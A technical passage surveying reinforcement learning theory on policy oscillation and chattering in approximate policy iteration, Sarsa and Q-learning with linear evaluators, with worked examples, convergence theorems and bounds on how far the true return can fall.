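Pendrith and McGarity (1998) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains*. They studied agents that can't tell certain states apart, which is also the effect of aggregation. They proved that with undiscounted Monte Carlo returns, an optimal policy is always stable, meaning the learner has no reason to leave it. The worst-case example also uses undiscounted Monte Carlo returns, yet the process leaves the optimal policy at once.

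The difference is in what the learner stores. Pendrith and McGarity's learner keeps a separate value for each action in each distinguishable situation, and averages the returns that followed that action. In the worst-case example, it would record 0 for going left from A and 2 for going right, and would keep going right. Their proof uses the fact that changing the action in one situation changes the total return by the probability of reaching that situation times the change in its recorded value, so an action that looks better on average is better. Young and Sutton's algorithm instead looks one step ahead and uses the shared value of B, which mixes returns from two different paths. Its evaluation doesn't bootstrap, but its greedy step uses an estimate in place of a return.

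The theorem fails when the evaluation uses bootstrapping. Pendrith and McGarity's 1997 workshop paper, *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, gives an example in which an agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 twice and can't remember the first choice when it makes the second. The reward is 2 for choosing 1 twice, 1 for choosing 0 twice, −2 for 0 followed by 1, and 0 for 1 followed by 0. One-step Q-learning gives both first actions the same value because both lead to the same observation, so the agent picks each about equally often. With a random first choice, the average reward at the second step is 0.5 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, so the agent abandons the optimal pair even if it starts there. Discounting can also break the theorem.

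The theorem ensures that a learner can stay at the best policy, but not that it will get there. In the same example, choosing 0 twice is also stable under Monte Carlo learning, because changing either choice alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0 or −2.

### Which guarantees the examples rule out

In the worst-case example, the process converges to the worse policy from every start, and we can make the resulting loss as large as we like. This happens even though the environment is deterministic, the evaluator can represent the optimal policy, and the evaluation error on visited states is zero for each deterministic policy. So no general bound can limit the loss using only the evaluation error on the states that the current policy visits.

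A proof of convergence doesn't rule out settling on the worst policy, even if it shows that there is only one fixed point. Nor does a guarantee that the agent will keep visiting every state. *Does DQN Learn?* (2022) describes a discounted problem in which Q-learning with linear estimates and continual random exploration always converges to the worst of four deterministic policies, without any chattering. The agent encounters every state and action infinitely often, but with the given features, the algorithm must still trade accuracy in some states for accuracy in others.

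The examples are compatible with guarantees that cover the unvisited states. When the process goes left in the worst-case example, the evaluation error over all five states is 3, and both this error and the loss grow if we raise the last reward on the right, so a bound based on the largest error over all states still holds. But Young and Sutton cite Rémi Munos's observation that most practical algorithms do not control this largest error, because they minimise an average error over the states in their data. Guarantees based on such an average also need an assumption about how well the data cover the states that other policies would visit.

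## What is chattering, and how good are the policies it switches between?

Fully evaluating a policy can take a long time, and most learning algorithms change the policy before the evaluation is finished. Optimistic policy iteration moves the parameters part of the way towards the values that fit the current policy, takes a greedy step, and continues from those parameters. At the extreme, the policy can change after every update.

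Sarsa is named after the five things it uses in each update: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and then chooses action a′ in state s′, Sarsa moves the estimate Q(s, a) a small distance towards r + γQ(s′, a′). The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores at random.

### One weight that stops at a boundary

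The two-state example from earlier shows how partial evaluation affects a cycle. Its evaluator has one weight, w. Staying, the good policy, is greedy when w is below 1.11, and leaving, which earns nothing, is greedy when w is above 1.11. The fitted weights are 8.76 for staying and 0 for leaving, so each policy's fitted weight makes the other policy greedy.

Suppose each update samples states in proportion to how often the current policy visits them, and changes w by a step size α times the sampled state's error times its feature. The expected change in w is then α(0.98 − 0.112w) under the policy of staying and −0.7αw under the policy of leaving. When w is small, the agent stays and w rises towards 8.76. Once w passes 1.11, leaving becomes the greedy policy and w falls back towards 0.

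Near the boundary, w rises by 0.86α per update when the policy is to stay and falls by 0.78α when it is to leave. With α fixed at 0.1 and no noise, w eventually moves between about 1.03 and 1.20. If α shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity, w converges to 1.11. But the expected update is nonzero on both sides of the boundary, so w can't settle on either side and the policy keeps switching forever.

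The two speeds also determine how often the agent follows each policy. The rises and falls in w have to cancel, so 48% of the updates are under staying and 52% are under leaving. Staying earns 0.98 per step on average and leaving earns 0, so the agent averages about 0.47 per step. A smaller step size makes w steadier but doesn't change these shares. The final weight gives state 1 an estimated value of 1.11, which isn't its true value under either policy.

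### Gordon's example

Gordon's 1996 internal report, *Chattering in SARSA(λ)*, has a slightly larger example. Gopalan and Thoppe restate it with three parameters, and their costs appear here as negative rewards. An agent chooses between an upper and a lower path. The reward for the first step is 0 on both paths. The reward for the second step, where the agent has no choice, is −2 on the upper path and −1 on the lower one. One parameter estimates the value of choosing the upper path, another that of choosing the lower path, and the third is a shared estimate for the second step on both paths.

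The lower path is better, but Sarsa can't learn this from its targets, because the target for either choice is the same shared estimate. The result depends on how fast each path's estimate follows the shared one. If the agent takes the path that looks better 90% of the time and the other 10%, the estimate for the better-looking path moves nine times as fast as the other.

Suppose all three parameters start at 0. The first rewards pull the shared estimate below the other two. The preferred path's estimate then falls faster than the other path's and drops below it, so the agent starts to prefer the other path. Then the same happens to that path. If we follow only the expected updates, the agent divides its time equally between the paths and all three parameters converge to −1.5.

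If all three start at −3 instead, the shared estimate rises above the other two. The preferred path's estimate now rises faster than the other path's, so the agent keeps whichever path it preferred first. All three parameters converge to −1.9 if that was the upper path and to −1.1 if it was the lower one. In a real run, random exploration can still reverse the preference later, when the estimates are almost equal.

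Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that, with shrinking step sizes, every run converges to a point where the three parameters are equal. With 10% exploration, their common value can be anything from −1.9 to −1.1, and it may differ from run to run. The policy can keep switching even then, because the two paths are tied at every such point. If the step size is 1/n in episode n, the shared estimate is the average of all rewards so far, so the common value is also the agent's average return. Convergence therefore doesn't determine whether the agent mostly takes the better path, mostly the worse one, or divides its time between them.

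### Parameters that stay in a bounded region

Four years after that report, Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) that Sarsa's parameters may oscillate in this way but can't diverge. The theorem covers linear evaluators and a version of Sarsa that changes its policy only between episodes. It also requires that the agent can reach every state and that exploration never stops.

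The proof starts with a fixed policy. In that case Sarsa is an ordinary evaluation method, and its expected updates bring the parameters closer to the point that fits the policy. When the policy changes, the updates move the parameters towards a different point. There are only finitely many policies, so some sphere contains all of these points. Gordon shows that if the sphere is large enough, the expected update under every policy leads back towards it from anywhere outside. Switching between policies therefore can't move the parameters farther and farther away without limit.

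The same argument applies to V(0), which learns values of states instead of actions. The backgammon program TD-Gammon used a version of V(0) with a neural network, which the theorem doesn't cover. Q-learning has no such guarantee and can diverge with a linear evaluator even if the agent's behaviour is fixed, because its targets use the value of the greedy action while the data come from some other policy.

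Gordon writes that the bound is too loose to be of much practical use. One reason is that the sphere in the proof has to be much larger than the spread of the points inside it when a policy's updates pull only weakly in some direction, for instance because the agent seldom visits the states that would correct an error there. Even a tight sphere wouldn't determine how good the policies are. In the two-state example, any region that contains the fitted weights of both policies must cover 0 to 8.76, and includes weights for which the best policy is greedy and weights for which the useless one is. Gordon suggests that much tighter bounds may be possible when only a few policies are greedy after an initial period, which he says often happens in practice.

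Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy independently reached similar results in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Approximate Value Iteration and Temporal-Difference Learning* (2000), showing that approximate value iteration may have no fixed point. The two-state example has none when states are weighted by the on-policy distribution, because neither policy's fitted weight lies in its own greedy region. Without a fixed point, the algorithm cannot settle in the ordinary sense, whatever the starting point, step size or amount of data. De Farias and Van Roy also gave a variant, based on learning with exploration, that always has at least one fixed point.

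### Sutton's question

In 1999, Richard Sutton listed the behaviour of Sarsa among the open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning. In the passage that Gopalan and Thoppe quote, he observes that the parameters have no fixed point but don't diverge, and that "they seem to chatter in the neighborhood of a good policy". He thought this could be perfectly satisfactory in practice, and asked whether theory could describe such a solution and what could be guaranteed about the solution's quality.

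The standard way to analyse a learning algorithm with small, noisy steps is to replace it with a differential equation, which gives the direction and speed of the expected update at every point. The noise averages out as the steps shrink, and the algorithm ends up where the solutions of the equation end up. This works when the expected update changes smoothly with the parameters, but in Sarsa and Q-learning the expected update jumps whenever the parameters enter a new greedy region.

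Gopalan and Thoppe illustrate the difficulty with a single number θ. The algorithm subtracts the step size from θ when θ is positive and adds it otherwise, so with shrinking steps θ converges to 0. In the corresponding differential equation, θ has velocity −1 when it is positive and +1 otherwise. A path starting at 0 would have to increase at velocity +1, but any positive θ must have velocity −1. No path starting at 0 can therefore satisfy the equation, even though the algorithm converges to 0.

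A differential inclusion solves this problem by allowing a set of velocities at each point. In the example, the set contains only −1 when θ is positive and only +1 when θ is negative, but at 0 it contains everything from −1 to +1. Since this includes a velocity of 0, θ can stay at 0. The weight in the two-state example behaves the same way, with a velocity of +0.86 just below the boundary and −0.78 just above it.

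For Sarsa and Q-learning with linear evaluators, the analysis has three steps.

1. Divide the parameter space into greedy regions. Within a region, the expected update has the linear form b − Aθ, where θ is now the vector of parameters and the vector b and matrix A depend on the policy. The update is zero at θ = A⁻¹b. Gopalan and Thoppe call this point the policy's landmark. It is the policy's fitted parameter vector.
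2. At a boundary, allow the velocities of all the adjoining regions and every weighted average of them (their convex combinations).
3. Prove that the algorithm's parameters follow the solutions of the resulting inclusion. A run whose parameters stay bounded must then converge to a set in which the inclusion permits endless motion, such as a resting point or a closed loop.

The two velocities at a boundary determine how the parameters move there. If both point across it in the same direction, the parameters cross. If both point away from it, the parameters leave on one side or the other. If both point towards it, the parameters are trapped and slide along the boundary. Their sliding velocity is a weighted average of the two velocities, with weights that make the components across the boundary cancel. Sliding can end at a point where the two velocities have exactly opposite directions and their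 weighted average is zero. Gopalan and Thoppe call such a point a sliding-mode attractor if it draws in nearby solutions. The parameters converge there while the policy keeps switching, and the weights are the shares of updates made under each policy.

### Three endings from one start

To show these behaviours in practice, Gopalan and Thoppe ran a simplified DQN on a problem with two states and two actions. It kept the memory of past transitions and the target network, an older copy of the parameters used to compute the targets, but replaced the neural network with a two-parameter linear evaluator. They chose the features so that the parameters (1, 0) give exactly the right value for every action under the optimal policy. The usual explanation, that the evaluator lacks capacity, therefore does not apply.

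All runs started from the same parameters, for which the optimal policy was already greedy. One run ended at the optimal policy, another converged to a suboptimal one, and a third ended up oscillating between two suboptimal policies. The step size was 2/n at update n, so the first few updates were large, and chance could move the runs into different regions before the steps became small.

The problem's published rewards, transition probabilities and features are enough to calculate how good each policy is and where its landmark lies. The table lists each policy by the action it takes in each state.

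| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | True value of state 1 | True value of state 2 | Landmark lies in the region of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.58 | 1.91 | the same policy |
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 | −0.55 | the same policy |
| 1 | 1 | −1.34 | −1.52 | the policy below |
| 1 | 2 | −2.38 | −2.76 | the policy above |

The first two policies are stable, and the last two lead to each other. The oscillating run therefore ended up switching between the two worst of the four policies, after starting with the best.

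Chattering also divides updates unequally between the policies. The sliding-mode attractor is at about (−1.07, 0.20), where the expected update under the third policy is 8.5 times as large as the opposing update under the fourth. One update under the third policy therefore cancels 8.5 under the fourth, so roughly nine in ten updates take place under the fourth, which is the worst policy.

Both of these policies take action 1 in state 1, although action 2 is better. Under the worst policy, taking action 2 once in state 1 would raise the return from −2.38 to −1.65. But at the attractor, the evaluator's estimates are −2.89 for action 2 and −2.03 for action 1. The agent picks an action uniformly at random on 5% of steps, so it tries action 2 on only 2.5% of its visits to state 1, which is too few to have much influence on the fit.

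Gopalan and Thoppe identify four resting points for this problem: the landmarks of the two stable policies, the sliding-mode attractor, and a point on another boundary that the parameters leave after the slightest disturbance. They don't prove that there are no others. If the features can represent the optimal values exactly, those values are a resting point, but such features don't rule out others. Having a separate parameter for every state and action does, because the largest gap between the estimates and the optimal values then shrinks along every solution. Q-learning can then only end at the optimal values.

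The first version of the paper omitted the memory and the target network. The revised version, *Does DQN Learn?*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in April 2026, analyses idealised forms of both. The size of the memory, the refresh rate of the target network and the exact schedule of step sizes do not affect the inclusion. Tuning them may change which ending a run reaches, but it can't add or remove an ending.

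The choice of algorithm can determine whether runs chatter. In another of Gopalan and Thoppe's examples, Sarsa has a sliding-mode attractor on the boundary between two regions, and its runs chatter there. Q-learning has the same greedy regions but no such attractor there, and its runs continue to the landmark of a single policy. The two algorithms differ only in whether the target uses the next action the agent takes or the greedy one.

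Theory can describe a chattering solution, as Sutton hoped, but it can't guarantee that the solution is good. Sutton's impression may still be right for many problems. Checking this for a particular run requires measuring the true return of the policies the run switches between.

### Policies that change smoothly

Other convergence results for Sarsa assume that the policy doesn't jump. They require it to be Lipschitz continuous in the parameters, which means that a change in the parameters changes the action probabilities by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Softmax policies, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its estimated value, meet this condition. The usual exploration rule doesn't, because with two actions and 10% random exploration, a tiny change in the parameters can move an action's probability from 5% to 95% when the actions' estimated values are nearly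 equal.

With linear evaluators, the earlier proofs of convergence to a single point need L to be sufficiently small. This condition isn't needed when each state-action pair has its own parameter. Zhang (2022) cites a 2000 proof by Singh and colleagues that Sarsa then converges to the optimal policy, provided that the agent tries every action infinitely often and becomes greedy in the limit.

In *On the Chattering of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Laroche and Tachet des Combes allow L to be any finite number, but they prove convergence only to a bounded region. Unlike Gordon, they also show how fast the parameters get there. Their version of Sarsa moves the parameters back into a fixed ball whenever an update takes them outside it, which would keep them bounded anyway. The result is still useful because the region is much smaller than the ball, as long as the rewards are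 not too large. The analysis also covers expected Sarsa, which averages over the possible next actions, and Sarsa(λ), which uses rewards from several later steps.

The drawback of a small L is that the policy responds only weakly to differences in estimated value. As a softmax policy becomes greedier, L grows without bound, so the guarantee of a single limit point fails before the policy becomes fully greedy.

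## Why do greedy steps cycle where smaller steps settle?

A tiny change in the value estimates can make a greedy step reverse the policy, whereas policy gradient methods shift the action probabilities gradually in the direction that raises the true return. With Monte Carlo evaluation, a suitable evaluator and shrinking steps, these methods converge to a local optimum even when the features are too coarse to represent the values exactly. Wagner treats the two approaches as one method with different step lengths, in which a greedy step is a policy gradient step of infinite length. On this account, the policy cycles when greedy steps keep overshooting a policy that shorter steps would reach.

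### From a gradient step to a greedy step

The argument applies to softmax policies. Each action has a score θ·φ(s, a), the sum of its features φ weighted by the policy's parameters θ, and the policy chooses it with probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With two actions, if one's score is 2.2 higher, its probability is 90%. No finite difference in scores makes the probability 100%, so a softmax policy can approach a deterministic one only as its parameters grow without bound.

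The length of an ordinary gradient step is measured by the change in the parameters, while the length of a natural gradient step is measured by the change in the action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits. If J is the true return and F is the Fisher information matrix, which converts one measure into the other, the natural gradient is F⁻¹∇J. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) introduced this method to reinforcement learning and compared it with the ordinary gradient in a two-state example. The ordinary gradient learns slowly in states that the policy rarely visits, and in the example this makes the policy visit the more valuable state even less, down to one step in ten million. The natural gradient reaches the optimal policy about ten million times sooner.

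Two of Kakade's results connect the natural gradient to policy iteration.

1. Suppose the evaluator estimates how much better each action is than the policy's average in that state, using the same features as the policy. Its weights w are a least-squares fit to the true action values, with on-policy weighting. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives Fw = ∇J, so the fitted weights are the natural gradient.
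2. A step of length α changes each score to θ·φ + αw·φ. As α grows, the second term dominates, and all the probability goes to the action with the largest w·φ. A greedy step on the same evaluator would choose that action too.

This covers a single step from finite parameters. After one enormous step, the parameters are enormous too, and a second step of the same length may not outweigh them. Wagner's theorem therefore requires both the first step size and the ratio of each step size to the previous one to go to infinity (α₀ → ∞ and αₖ/αₖ₋₁ → ∞). The newest evaluation then dominates the sum of all earlier ones, and by induction the whole sequence of policies matches greedy policy iteration. The theorem also assumes that the natural gradient never vanishes and that the greedy policies retain an infinitely small amount of randomness.

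Wagner gives a more practical version that rescales θ whenever its length exceeds a cap c. The match with greedy iteration holds as c and α/c both go to infinity.

### A reward that only a random policy can earn

Wagner's simplest example has two decision states that look identical to the agent. Going left in the first leads to the second, and going right in the second gives a reward of 1. Any other choice ends the episode with no reward. A deterministic policy does the same thing in both states, so it gets 0. A policy that goes left with probability p averages p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 1/2.

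Monte Carlo evaluation averages the returns that followed each action, without distinguishing the states. The agent always visits the first state and visits the second with probability p, so the estimates are (1 − p)/(1 + p) for left and p/(1 + p) for right. Left therefore has an estimated advantage of (1 − 2p)/(1 + p), which is positive when p is below 1/2 and negative when p is above it, so the evaluation always points towards the best policy. This advantage is also the natural gradient for the difference between the two scores.

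The table follows a policy that starts by going left 90% of the time.

| Step length | Probability of left at the start and after each of five steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.69, 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.72, 0.54, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90, 0.12, 0.99, 0.47, 0.57, 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.90, 0.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| Greedy | 0.90, 0.00, 1.00, 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |

Near p = 1/2, a step of length α multiplies the distance from the optimum (measured in scores) by 1 − α/3. Steps shorter than 6 reduce this distance, while longer steps overshoot the optimum and end farther away. The greedy sequence alternates between two policies that earn no reward, even though every evaluation gives the correct direction for improvement.

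The row for 100 shows why the step lengths have to grow. The advantage of left is 1 under a policy that always goes right, but the advantage of right is only 0.5 under one that always goes left. One step to the left therefore takes two steps to undo, and the policy stays on the left for two rounds out of three.

Wagner calls a policy like the one at p = 1/2 an attractive stochastic policy. Exploration occasionally reaches the reward, which raises the estimate for whichever action the policy currently avoids. The greedy policy then switches to that action everywhere and misses the reward again.

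The cycle is consistent with Pendrith and McGarity's theorem, even though the agent uses undiscounted Monte Carlo returns and the two deterministic policies are equally good. This is because the agent meets the same observation twice in an episode, and a random exploratory action usually changes only one of the two choices. If the agent repeated its exploratory action whenever the same observation recurred, it would record 0 for both actions and have no reason to switch. Wagner cites this rule, known as consistent exploration, as a way to obtain convergence with Monte Carlo estimates.

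Coarse features can have the same effect even when no two states look identical. In another of Wagner's examples, the agent earns the reward only by going left, right and left in three successive states, and the evaluator's values for the middle state are the averages of its values for the outer two. If left looks better in both outer states, it must also look better in the middle one, so no greedy policy can earn the reward. Greedy iteration oscillates here too, even with Monte Carlo evaluation.

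When values are exact and states are fully observed, some deterministic policy is always optimal, and no stochastic policy attracts the process away from it. The optimum then lies at infinity, so no step can overshoot it. Wagner uses this to explain why greedy steps are safe in the exact case.

### Opportunities that do not exist

In these examples, a stochastic policy can earn the reward but a deterministic one can't. Bootstrapping can also make a reward appear available when no policy could earn it.

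For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions. Action 1 gives a reward of -0.5 and leads to a state with a final reward of 1, for a total of 0.5. Action 2 gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with a final reward of -0.5. Action 3 ends the episode with a reward of 0. The evaluator can't distinguish the two states, so it assigns both the average of the final rewards observed in them.

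- While the agent takes action 1, the shared value is 1. Action 2 seems to offer that 1 without the initial cost, so the greedy step switches to action 2.
- While the agent takes action 2, the shared value falls to −0.5. Action 3 now looks best.
- While the agent takes action 3 and tries the other two equally often, the shared value is 0.25. Action 2 looks best again.

The process alternates between actions 2 and 3 and never returns to action 1. Action 2 looks attractive because its estimate combines the low penalty of one path with the high reward of another. Once the agent takes action 2, the data come from that action alone and the apparent advantage disappears. Monte Carlo evaluation would assign the three actions values of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so the agent would choose action 1. Wagner's own example, adapted from Gordon, also has three actions and oscillates with bootstrapped evaluation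 but not with Monte Carlo evaluation.

Smaller steps would stop this cycle without finding a good policy. If the agent tries action 1 in 2% of episodes and takes action 2 in 4%, the shared value is zero. Actions 2 and 3 then look equally good, so a gradually changing policy settles at this mix, with an average return of −0.01.

Bertsekas's two-state cycle has a similar resting point, where the agent tries to stay 64% of the time. Settling there earns the same average reward as chattering.

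### Perkins and Precup's theorem

Another way to avoid overshooting is to keep the full evaluation but soften the greedy step. In *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* (2002), Perkins and Precup proved that the process then converges if the policy responds weakly enough to the estimated values. They describe this as the first convergence result for approximate policy iteration under similar computational assumptions.

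The algorithm runs Sarsa under a fixed policy until the weights of a linear evaluator converge, then computes the next policy from the resulting action values. The features must be linearly independent. Under every policy, the agent must be able to reach every state, and its returns to a state must not be limited to multiples of some period greater than one. The rule that turns action values into a policy must give every action at least some fixed probability ε and be Lipschitz continuous with a small enough constant L. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the process converges to the same policy from every start.

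The proof compares what happens to two different policies in one round.

1. If their action probabilities are close, they visit each state and take each action about equally often.
2. The evaluator's fitted weights depend on these frequencies, so the weights are also close. For some constant K, the distance between the two sets of estimated values is at most K times the distance between the policies.
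3. The distance between the next two policies is at most L times the distance between the values. If LK is below 1, each round brings any two policies closer together by at least a fixed factor, and there can be only one policy at which the process stops.

Continuity alone guarantees that a stopping point exists, but not that the process reaches it. In the left-right example, a softened step turns each probability p into a new probability, and a continuous curve from the interval [0, 1] into itself must meet the line on which the new p equals the old one. The greedy rule jumps across that line. If the agent divides the estimated values by a temperature τ and uses them as softmax scores, p = 1/2 is a stopping point at every temperature, but each round multiplies a small deviation from it by −1/(3τ). The process therefore settles at temperatures above 1/3 and cycles at temperatures below it.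 Perkins and Precup also constructed a case in which a continuous rule with too large a constant fails to converge.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable L exists but doesn't give its value, which depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the agent usually doesn't know. Perkins and Precup suggest starting with a large L and reducing it if a round fails to bring policies closer together.

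The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the final policy is good. At a very high temperature, the process converges almost immediately to a policy that picks actions nearly at random, whatever the rewards are. If the estimated values of two actions never differ by more than the temperature, a softmax policy never gives the action with the higher estimate a probability above about 73%. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) make the same objection to later proofs that need a small L and bounded estimates, in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, the retitled version of their chattering paper.

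Zhang and colleagues also reran Gordon's two-path example with softmax policies. At a temperature of 0.01 the estimates chattered, but dividing all the rewards by ten stopped the chattering. For a softmax policy, this has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by ten, so it also works by making the agent less responsive to differences in reward. Perkins and Precup raised the question of how well the resulting policies perform in 2002. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) left it to future work.

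### Why a softened policy misses the optimum

Wagner's *Optimistic policy iteration and natural actor-critic* gives a partial answer. If a softmax policy has a fixed temperature above zero and the evaluation is unbiased, greedy iteration can't converge to an optimal policy unless that policy chooses actions uniformly at random.

If the best policy mixes two actions, they must have equal value under that policy, since otherwise shifting probability towards the better one would raise the return. But a softmax policy gives actions of equal value equal probability, so the next update would replace an optimal mixture of two-thirds and one-third with an even split. If the best policy is deterministic, any softness in the policy prevents the process from reaching it. A second theorem shows that, with bounded returns and a smoothly varying gradient, the process can't settle arbitrarily close to a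 non-uniform optimum either.

This result doesn't affect the left-right example because its best policy happens to be uniform, so Wagner changed the example to give a reward of 1/4 for going left twice. The best policy now goes left two-thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 0.333. With a full evaluation in each round, the outcome depends on the temperature as follows.

| Temperature | Probability of left | Average return |
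|---|---|---|
| 1 | settles at 0.53 | 0.320 |
| 0.25 | settles at 0.58 | 0.328 |
| 0.2 | alternates between 0.28 and 0.91 | 0.222 and 0.291 |
| approaching 0 (greedy) | alternates between 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.250 |

Lowering the temperature moves the resting point towards the optimum, but the process starts to cycle before that point reaches it. The loss from stopping before the cycling starts is small in this case, and Wagner accepts that it may be negligible in practice.

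The 2013 paper also extends the link with gradient methods to optimistic policy iteration. If ŵ denotes the weights from a complete evaluation of the current policy and κ the fraction of the way that the evaluator moves towards them, the softmax parameters change to

θ + (κ/τ)ŵ − κθ.

The middle term is a natural gradient step of length κ/τ, so a lower temperature means a longer step. Perkins and Precup's condition ensures convergence by keeping the step short enough. The last term erases part of the current policy, or all of it when κ is 1, in which case the next policy depends only on the latest evaluation. In the exact case this does no harm because the values still identify the best actions. At an optimal mixture, however, the actions have equal values, so the evaluation contains no information about the right proportions.

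Lowering κ and τ together limits the step length while the erasing term disappears. In the limit this gives the natural actor-critic method, which keeps the current policy and adds a correction to it. Under standard conditions, this method converges to a local optimum. In Wagner's runs on the modified example, lowering both settings together brought the policy towards the optimum, but when κ stayed fixed, the policy either stopped short of it or oscillated. *Policy oscillation is overshooting*, Wagner's 2014 article in *Neural Networks*, argues the same for fully evaluated policies.

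### What overshooting doesn't explain

Greedy steps can overshoot a policy that smaller steps would reach, and so cycle around it. But smaller steps help only if they go in a useful direction, which they don't in Young and Sutton's worst-case example.

Wagner's argument about when greedy steps are safe is informal, and it assumes that the estimated gradient field is not too "curled". The true gradient always points uphill, so very small steps along it can't cycle. A bootstrapped evaluator may give directions that are not the gradient of any function, and following those could cause cycling at any step length. Wagner explicitly leaves this case aside.

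The account also doesn't predict how short the steps must be. The boundary between temperatures at which the method converges and those at which it doesn't depends on the problem, and Wagner doesn't determine where it lies. Long steps aren't always harmful. Du, Gower and colleagues prove in *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log Linear Policies* that natural gradient methods converge fast when their step lengths grow by a constant factor each round. Wagner's greedy limit requires faster growth, because the factor itself must go to infinity.

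## How far can the true return fall?

Every loss so far came from a particular problem with particular features, but there are also general limits that depend only on the discount factor γ and the evaluation error ε, which is the largest gap, over all states, between a policy's estimated and true values. One greedy step can lower a state's value by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). Over many rounds, the loss relative to the optimal policy can build up to 2γε/(1 − γ)². If the process settles on a single policy, that policy's loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

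| γ | One step, or after convergence | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18ε | 180ε |
| 0.99 | 198ε | 19,800ε |
| 0.999 | 1,998ε | 1,998,000ε |

Suppose γ is 0.99 and all rewards are between 0 and 1. Values are then between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The long-run bound is below 100 only if ε is below about 0.005, which is 1/20,000 of the range of values. The bound for a process that converges is below 100 if ε is below about 0.5.

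### One greedy step

The proof repairs the proof for exact policy iteration at the point where it broke.

1. The value of an action is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An error of at most ε in the state values therefore changes the value of an action by at most γε.
2. The greedy step picks the action with the highest estimated value. At worst, the estimate for this action is γε too high and the estimate for the old action is γε too low. Taking the new action once and then following the old policy therefore loses at most 2γε.
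3. The new policy takes such an action at every step, and a loss t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much. The total loss is at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).

A problem with two states, A and B, shows that this limit can't be lowered. From either state, the agent can go to A with a reward of 0 or to B with a reward of −2γε. Always going to A is optimal and has a return of 0. Suppose the evaluator estimates the value of A as −ε and the value of B as +ε. Going to A then appears to be worth −γε, and going to B appears to be worth −2γε + γε = −γε. If ties are broken in favor of B, the new policy always goes to B, and its return is exactly 2γε/(1 − γ) below the optimum. If the evaluator makes the same two errors for the new policy, the actions tie again and the process can stay at that policy, so the bound for a process that converges can't be lowered either.

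The bound often overstates the loss. Adding the same amount to every estimate changes no decision, so we can replace ε with half the spread between the highest and lowest error. In the machine example, the evaluator underestimated the value of the broken state by 0.2 and got the other two right. The bound is 3.6 with ε = 0.2 and 1.8 with half the spread, 0.1, while the actual loss was 0.563.

### Many rounds

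Let d be the current policy's largest loss relative to the optimal policy, and let g stand for the one-step limit 2γε/(1 − γ).

1. If the evaluation were exact, taking the best-looking action once and then following the current policy would lose at most γd, because the current policy's shortfall would begin one step later.
2. Evaluation error adds at most 2γε to this, as before.
3. After the first step, however, the agent follows the new policy instead of the current one. The new policy's values can be lower by up to g, and this adds at most γg.
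4. Since 2γε + γg = g, the new policy's loss is at most γd + g.

Each round therefore multiplies the old loss by γ and adds at most g. If this continues, the loss can approach but not exceed g/(1 − γ), which is 2γε/(1 − γ)².

If the process has converged, the new policy is the same as the current one, so the third step adds nothing. Then d ≤ γd + 2γε, which gives d ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the long-run bound comes entirely from the possibility that the policy gets worse from one round to the next. Bertsekas considers the tighter bound an important advantage of methods that guarantee convergence.

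The recurrence also limits the loss after a few rounds. With γ = 0.99, a process that starts at the optimal policy can be at most 198ε below optimal after one round and about 1,890ε below after ten. If the greedy step can also pick an action whose estimated value is up to η below the best, the long-run bound becomes (2γε + η)/(1 − γ)². *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant, 2023) uses this form because it also covers methods that soften the greedy step.

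A better bound applies when the estimates are close to the *optimal* values instead of the current policy's. If every estimate is within ξ of the optimal value, the greedy policy loses at most 2γξ/(1 − γ), a result *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) quotes alongside the classical long-run bound. Policy iteration doesn't automatically meet this condition, because even a perfect evaluation of a bad policy can be far from the optimal values.

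### A mistake that moves up a chain

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed in their 1996 book that the long-run bound is tight, using an example with a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, describe this example in terms of rewards and use it to show that the same bound is tight for approximate value iteration.

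In state 1, the only action is to stay, with a reward of 0. In every other state i, the agent can move down one state with a reward of 0 or stay with a negative reward of −2ε(γ − γⁱ)/(1 − γ). The optimal policy moves down until it reaches state 1, and its value is 0 in every state.

Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 1, so that staying gives −1.8 in state 2 and −3.42 in state 3. Policy iteration starts with the optimal policy.

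1. The true values are all 0. The evaluator puts state 1 at −1 and state 2 at +1. In state 2, moving down looks worth 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and staying looks worth −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. The tie allows the greedy step to choose staying.
2. The new policy stays in state 2 forever, which is worth −1.8/(1 − 0.9) = −18. State 3, from which it moves down into state 2, is worth −16.2. The evaluator puts these states at −19 and −15.2. In state 3, moving down now looks worth 0.9 × (−19) = −17.1, and staying looks worth −3.42 + 0.9 × (−15.2) = −17.1, so the greedy step can choose staying there.
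3. The same greedy step corrects the mistake in state 2, where moving down to state 1 is clearly better. The next policy therefore stays only in state 3, which is worth −34.2.

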